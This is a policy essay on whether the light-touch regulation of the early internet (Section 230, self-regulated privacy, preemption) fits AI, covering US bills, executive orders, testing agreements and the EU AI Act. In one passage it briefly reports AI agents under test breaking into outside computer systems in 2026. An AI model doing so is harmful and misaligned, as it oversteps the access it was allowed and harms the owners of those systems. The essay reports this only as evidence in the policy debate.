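Government helped build the industry long before choosing to regulate it lightly. The Princeton sociologist Paul Starr wrote in The American Prospect (2019) that federal agencies, mainly the Defense Department, financed and guided most of the development of computers and electronic communication from the 1940s to the early 1970s. That work included ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Regulation also encouraged AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to spend heavily on research, and other companies could license its inventions, including the transistor.

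Rules for telephone companies also gave internet companies much of their freedom. AT&T controlled which devices could connect to its network until federal decisions in 1956 and 1968 loosened that control and opened the way for modems. Telephone companies had to carry traffic without discrimination, and the government exempted internet providers from certain network charges. A start-up could therefore reach customers without asking the telephone company's permission. Thierer could fairly answer that regulation had helped to protect AT&T's monopoly, and Starr agrees that it did. But by the 1990s, permissionless innovation on the internet depended partly on rules that stopped network owners from blocking it.

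Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), makes a similar point in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He counts over 100 rulemakings and other actions the FCC took to carry out the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which aimed to open telephone and cable markets to competition. Apart from Section 230 and the rules against indecent content, the act contained little about the internet. Wheeler credits the success of companies such as Google and Facebook to open standards and open networks, which let them reach users freely. The number of FCC actions doesn't show whether they were effective, and Wheeler admits that telephone, cable and broadcasting companies later consolidated.

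Immigration and labor law probably helped as well. Ramzanali (2025), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a House subcommittee that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was introduced by eight researchers at an American company, six of them born abroad. He also mentioned California's ban on noncompete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving to join or start a competitor. Some legal scholars think the ban is a large part of why California has led in technology. The ban is a state regulation that restricts companies, so it fits awkwardly with a theory that credits light federal policy.

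All of these causes could have worked together. Low liability is most convincing as an explanation for American success in search engines, social media and online marketplaces, which depend on other people's content. But American companies also lead in operating systems and chip design, where Section 230 makes little difference, so something else must explain much of their success.

### The comparison with Europe

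American officials still use Europe as a warning. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that Europe's digital rules had held back its technology, and urged Europe to follow the American model, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, rejects this explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), arguing that more basic differences produced the gap. European companies have to sell across many national markets with different languages and laws, and they have less access to capital for growth. Europe's bankruptcy laws are harsher on founders who fail, and it has attracted fewer talented immigrants.

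Bradford's explanation still leaves regulation partly to blame, because differences between national laws help divide the European market. This gives some support to the single national AI policy that Thierer and Huddleston want. But a single rule can also be strict, as the GDPR is, and it was meant partly to harmonize the member states' privacy laws.

Europe was also less precautionary in the internet's early years than Thierer's contrast suggests. In June 2000 the EU adopted the Electronic Commerce Directive, which shielded services from liability for other people's content that they transmitted or hosted. A host kept this protection if it did not know about illegal material, or removed it promptly after finding out. The directive also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

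Chander points out that this protected hosts less than Section 230 did. It left out search engines, allowed countries to require some care in detecting illegal activity, and set no formal procedure for notices, so a host could not be sure when it "knew" about illegal activity. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that eBay could lose protection from L'Oréal's trademark claims if it had played an active role in the sales. Chander contrasts this with an American case that eBay won. But Section 230 does not cover trademark claims, and eBay was already a very large company by 2011.

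The directive's conditional shield was not enough to produce a European Google. Comparing the two regions does not isolate the effect of America's broader shield, because they also differed in capital, language, copyright law and much else. YouTube grew into a very large platform under the notice-and-removal rule in American copyright law, which resembles the directive's. A duty to act on notice evidently does not rule out such growth, though YouTube also had Section 230 to protect it from other claims.

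### How privacy self-regulation fared

The Framework relied on companies to protect privacy voluntarily and promised to reconsider if they failed. A Commerce Department agency had already proposed a voluntary system of notice and consent and said this system should become the basis for mandatory rules if companies did not act.

By 2000 the FTC had concluded that the voluntary approach to privacy was not enough. Its survey of commercial websites found that only about a fifth even partly met all four of its standards (notice, choice, access and security). Only about 8 percent displayed a privacy seal, although Magaziner had expected consumers to favor sites that had one. In May 2000 the agency voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. Congress did not pass one, so the threat of legislation that was supposed to make self-regulation work was not carried out.

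The American Prospect essay explains that the FTC could then act mainly against companies that deceived consumers or broke their own privacy policies. This gave companies a reason to promise very little. States eventually began to legislate, and Marar counts more than 20 with comprehensive privacy laws. Businesses now complain about this patchwork of state laws, but it developed partly because Congress had left privacy alone for so long.

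A statute would not necessarily have worked much better. COPPA was easy to avoid, because many general-audience websites banned children under 13, who then lied about their age. Chander cites a 2011 estimate that nearly 7.5 million children under 13 were using Facebook. The early results of the GDPR also disappointed Starr, because large companies easily got users to click on consent forms while small ones struggled with the cost of compliance.

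Chander thinks weak privacy law helped American companies grow by letting them collect data to sell targeted advertising and adjust new features after watching how people reacted. If so, the loss of privacy was part of how the policy worked, and advocates who credit the policy with the growth should count that loss against it.

### Concentration and disinformation

Starr also blames unregulated markets for monopoly and disinformation. By 2019, he wrote, Amazon had nearly half of online sales, and Google and Facebook were taking almost all the growth in digital advertising. He traces this mainly to weak antitrust enforcement, which allowed Facebook to buy Instagram and WhatsApp. The Framework had listed ensuring competition among government's proper tasks, so the fault here lies more with the officials who later neglected that task. Starr thinks the Clinton administration's antitrust case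 against Microsoft probably kept the company from crushing Google.

Starr argues that platforms had little reason to separate truth from falsehood because they were not accountable for what users posted. Meanwhile, newspapers lost their advertising, and about a fifth of local papers closed. Section 230 probably contributed less to these problems than he implies. Without it, advertisers would still have moved online, and lawsuits over many false political statements would have failed because the First Amendment protects them.

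Larry Irving, one of the harshest critics, had helped to make the policy as an assistant secretary of commerce and a principal internet adviser to Clinton and Gore. In *Twenty-Five Years Later* (Rotenberg and Irving, 2018), he and Marc Rotenberg, a longtime privacy advocate, wrote that progressives had abandoned democratic institutions and the rule of law when it came to internet companies. They complained that companies designed their own oversight, and that Section 230 had grown from a clarification of case law into protection for conduct such as facilitating sex trafficking. They also blamed advocacy groups for staying silent about the new monopolies. Irving's change of mind is notable because his own agency had proposed the voluntary privacy system.

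Thierer and a co-author replied that the country owed the Clinton administration "a debt of gratitude, not a lecture". They credited the Framework with an extraordinary burst of innovation, and pointed out that Rotenberg and Irving's 1993 policy papers had called for broad participation in making internet policy. That would answer someone who rejected such participation altogether, but Rotenberg and Irving were complaining that companies had come to dominate the process. The reply also says that the two men had wanted a national agency to govern the internet, though their 2018 essay does not propose one. It barely addresses the harms they described, and it assumes that the policy caused the innovation.

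Wheeler draws his lesson for AI from market concentration. He wants government to regulate how dominant companies behave instead of defining the technology. AI depends on chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and a company that controls one of these can shut competitors out of the next. Wheeler would have an expert agency first require fair access to computing power, models and distribution, then address safety testing, civil rights and consumer protection.

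Wheeler says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But a law could give auditors access to a model without giving competitors access. Opening models to competitors would help new companies but could spread dangerous capabilities, so Wheeler makes access subject to national security and safety protections.

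## Whether the internet precedent applies to AI

Even if light regulation produced American success on the internet, and the benefits outweighed the harm, the same policy would suit AI only if AI resembles the internet in the ways that made the policy work. Critics say the two differ in who creates the content, how bad the harm could be, and how well older laws apply.

### Who is liable for what a model produces

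Section 230 protects a service from claims over information someone else provided. A chatbot's answer fits this description poorly. The user supplies a prompt, but the company chose the training data, adjusted the model and decided how it runs. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told a Senate committee in March that the company is therefore largely responsible for the answer and has no immunity under the statute's text (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*). A social network that hosts a picture a user made with AI may still have immunity.

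*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes this reading as generally accepted. Plaintiffs are already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one case has settled. Carson still wants Congress to write this reading into law because he fears that courts will follow *Zeran* and extend the immunity beyond the statute's text.

This difference considerably weakens the argument from the internet. The best evidence that American law helped internet companies concerns their low liability, and AI companies will not have comparable protection unless Congress creates it. Thierer prefers lawsuits to prior approval, but protection as broad as Section 230's would block many of those lawsuits, so it is hard to use Section 230 as a model while also relying on the courts.

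The White House proposed a narrower liability shield in its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which would stop states from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted by Lawfare. The law firm Proskauer notes that this works differently from Section 230, which concerns who counts as a publisher, but would serve a similar purpose. The case for it is also similar, because a developer cannot foresee every crime its users will commit, just as Prodigy could not read every message.

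Many cases will involve both a criminal user and a design choice. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice model to imitate a woman's grandson, and she loses her savings. She might sue the developer, arguing that the model was defectively designed because it lacked a safeguard that competitors include. The developer would respond that the fraudster's crime caused her loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* identifies this as a question that the White House framework raises and Section 230 cannot resolve. Courts are already moving toward liability for product design. Schonander and MacCarthy report that plaintiffs have begun to get around Section 230 by suing social media companies over addictive features rather than users' posts.

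### Whether the first law becomes the last

Carson's larger objection is to starting with a shield or a ban on state laws. He told the senators that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law", where a meta-law settles who will govern an industry instead of how. His example is Section 230. When Congress passed it, only 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. Its immunity was so broad that courts never worked out what platforms owed to the people they harmed, and states could not try their own rules. Once the industry had grown, repeal became very difficult.

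The history supports a weaker version of this claim. Congress passed laws on copyright and children's privacy soon after 1996 and amended Section 230 in 2018. But it has left Section 230's basic immunity in place, and lawsuits over platform design have made progress only after nearly thirty years.

Carson also overstates what the AI proposals would do. He says preemption would remove a state's authority to apply its tort and consumer-protection law to AI. But the 2025 House moratorium would have left general laws in force, and the White House framework would keep state laws against fraud. His objection applies better to the proposed shield for developers, which could also limit general laws.

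The obvious answer to Carson is to give preemption an expiry date, though Congress made the temporary ban on internet taxes permanent. Carson would instead have Congress preempt state laws only if it also creates a federal system. He suggests that agencies could set liability standards by category of risk, that companies could earn legal protection by passing independent audits, and that Congress could require liability insurance priced according to what a system can do. None of this requires Congress to know what AI will look like in ten years. The insurance may be the hardest part, because insurers base prices on past losses and have few to use for the most serious AI harms.

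### Whether harm can teach in time

Magaziner argued for trying private rules first because government can legislate later. That reasoning holds if people notice the harm and can trace it, the early cases are small, and someone can repair the damage. Ordinary online fraud mostly meets these conditions, since a customer sees that money is missing and a bank can often return it.

Critics doubt that the most advanced AI will meet them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside computer systems. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers knew what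 those models could do.

The incidents are good evidence that harm can be hard to see. If a model can do damage before anyone sells it, regulators who watch only products on the market will miss the first warnings. The incidents are weaker evidence for the letter's claim that the risks are "plausibly existential", which depends on what more capable models might do.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that waiting could fail even if officials were willing to act. AI may improve exponentially, especially if models help to build their successors, and institutions tend to recognize such growth late. The International Energy Agency, for example, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until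 the danger is obvious may not be ready in time.

Winter and Bullock nevertheless oppose early restriction. They think the hands-off approach to the internet has held up better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also have some sympathy for the complaint that governments overregulated nuclear power, which could have replaced dirtier fuels and saved many lives.

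Nobody would apply permissionless innovation to nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock think transformative AI could have military uses of similar importance. They conclude that people who would leave AI to the market (they name Thierer) usually assume it will not become that powerful.

Their alternative is to avoid heavy regulation now but spend almost without limit on preparing government to regulate later. Government would need expert staff, good information and flexible legal powers. Taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible.

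Advocates of a light touch could accept much of this. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) itself says that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models. Legal powers are harder to agree on. A government that understood a model perfectly but had no power to stop its release would have to wait for a new law, which takes time to write. To avoid that delay, Congress would have to grant some emergency power in advance, which is close to what Thierer wants to prevent.

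Huddleston accepts that government may need to deal with specific problems such as cybersecurity, but thinks AI's future is as hard to foresee as the internet's was in 1996. That uncertainty extends to AI's harms, so it does not make waiting safe.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, denies that the light touch was a mistake. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he wrote that no lawmaker or regulator thirty years ago expected the internet to produce robust e-commerce markets, and that stricter regulation would have been disastrous. He is wrong about what they expected, since the Framework forecast rapid growth in online sales.

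Londoño argues more persuasively that government can look for danger without licensing anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with most of the leading companies to test their models before release. He sees CAISI as an "early alert system". It would also serve Winter and Bullock's purpose, but only while companies choose to take part.

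Thierer recently argued against a much stricter proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The bill would also pause AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman warned that it would damage economic growth, national security and free speech. They also pointed out that Sanders wants to fund public programs from AI profits, which a pause would shrink. These are serious objections to a ban, but they have much less force against testing a handful of the most powerful models, which is nearer to what Carson's coalition asked for.

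### Whether existing law is enough

Thierer and Huddleston expect existing law to deal with most of AI's harms. The Cato Institute argued the same in its response to the White House framework, saying that there is "no AI exception to existing law" and that state attorneys general can already use laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. The argument is plainly right for ordinary scams. Schonander and MacCarthy agree that AI companies must obey consumer law and want Congress to affirm this, but they also want new rules against catastrophic harm and a requirement that companies assess how automated decisions affect consumers.

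Existing law is less clear about software that injures people. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) explains that license agreements and private settlements resolve many software disputes, so courts have set few precedents. It quotes two legal scholars who had found no case in which a court held a software engineer professionally negligent for failing to write reasonably secure code. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the driver who was supposed to be watching the road, but not the company.

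Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the light touch has itself made existing law inadequate. They borrow from programming the idea of "technical debt," which builds up when shortcuts taken to finish a product make each new feature harder to build. Government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other industries instead of passing ones that suit a new technology. AI companies train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run them on a few companies' cloud servers, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, so their problems with privacy and, as Wheeler also argues, competition carry over to AI.

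Their best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Without a suitable law, officials still intervened, but they used an unsuitable one, with little warning and no settled procedure, even though a predictable legal environment was a goal of the Framework.

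Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt self-regulation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. They reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under a government agency's supervision. The privacy seals of the 1990s had no comparable statute behind them.

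One weakness of the debt metaphor is that a law written for a new technology can itself soon be out of date, as the home-taping act was. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency that could update its rules, which would partly solve this problem. But the agency would cover safety testing, competition and data protection together, and Congress has failed to agree on a privacy law since 2000. They accept that narrower laws for the few companies building the most advanced models may be necessary today.

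### How far Washington has followed the precedent

In March 2026 the White House was still following the internet precedent closely. Its framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to let states keep their laws on child protection, fraud and zoning. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quoted that passage with approval. The Cato Institute saw the framework as a sign that the administration remained committed to the approach that had let America lead in the internet age.

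The comparison was already awkward because, as GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* observed, people had mostly seen the early internet as a way to connect the world, whereas governments see AI as central to national security. That concern soon affected policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed officials. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. Economic advisers worried about delays, while national security officials feared a major cyberattack.

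The disagreement was hard to settle. Later that month President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. He issued a version of the order on 2 June. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), it asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. Because sharing is voluntary, the order was still nominally light-touch, unlike the export-control order against Anthropic the same month.

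Congress moved away from the precedent too. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included federal duties, requiring frontier developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year for testing. Huddleston welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress was taking charge, without endorsing its details. In July the two sponsored a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

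By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none has become law.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
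| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Preemption had been the main practical aim of Thierer's campaign. The proposals also suggest that Congress can set different defaults for different kinds of AI. The MONITOR Act would put the most advanced models under something like the precautionary principle but change nothing for a small company selling scheduling software. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so speed remains a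 problem.

In the meantime, the administration is relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House in September. They have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The arrangement resembles the Framework's plan for privacy, which also relied on voluntary codes and audits.

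### The European alternative

The European Union has written its AI rules into law. According to the European Commission, the AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with different duties and starting dates.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025 for most |
| High | Software that sorts job applications; credit scoring | Risk assessment, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
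| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026 for new systems |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters; video games | No new rules | Not applicable |

The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into the lowest risk level. For most AI, the European default is therefore close to permissionless innovation. Europe differs sharply from America on tools that rank job applicants. Makers of these tools will have to assess their risks, check their data for bias and document how they work before selling them.

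Separate EU rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Companies whose models could pose risks across society must assess and reduce those risks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

The EU's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, were originally due in August 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that the EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Thierer and Huddleston can fairly cite this as an example of the pacing problem. But the EU kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, and the law that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties on hiring software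 are still a year away, so nobody can yet measure whether they deter companies or protect applicants.
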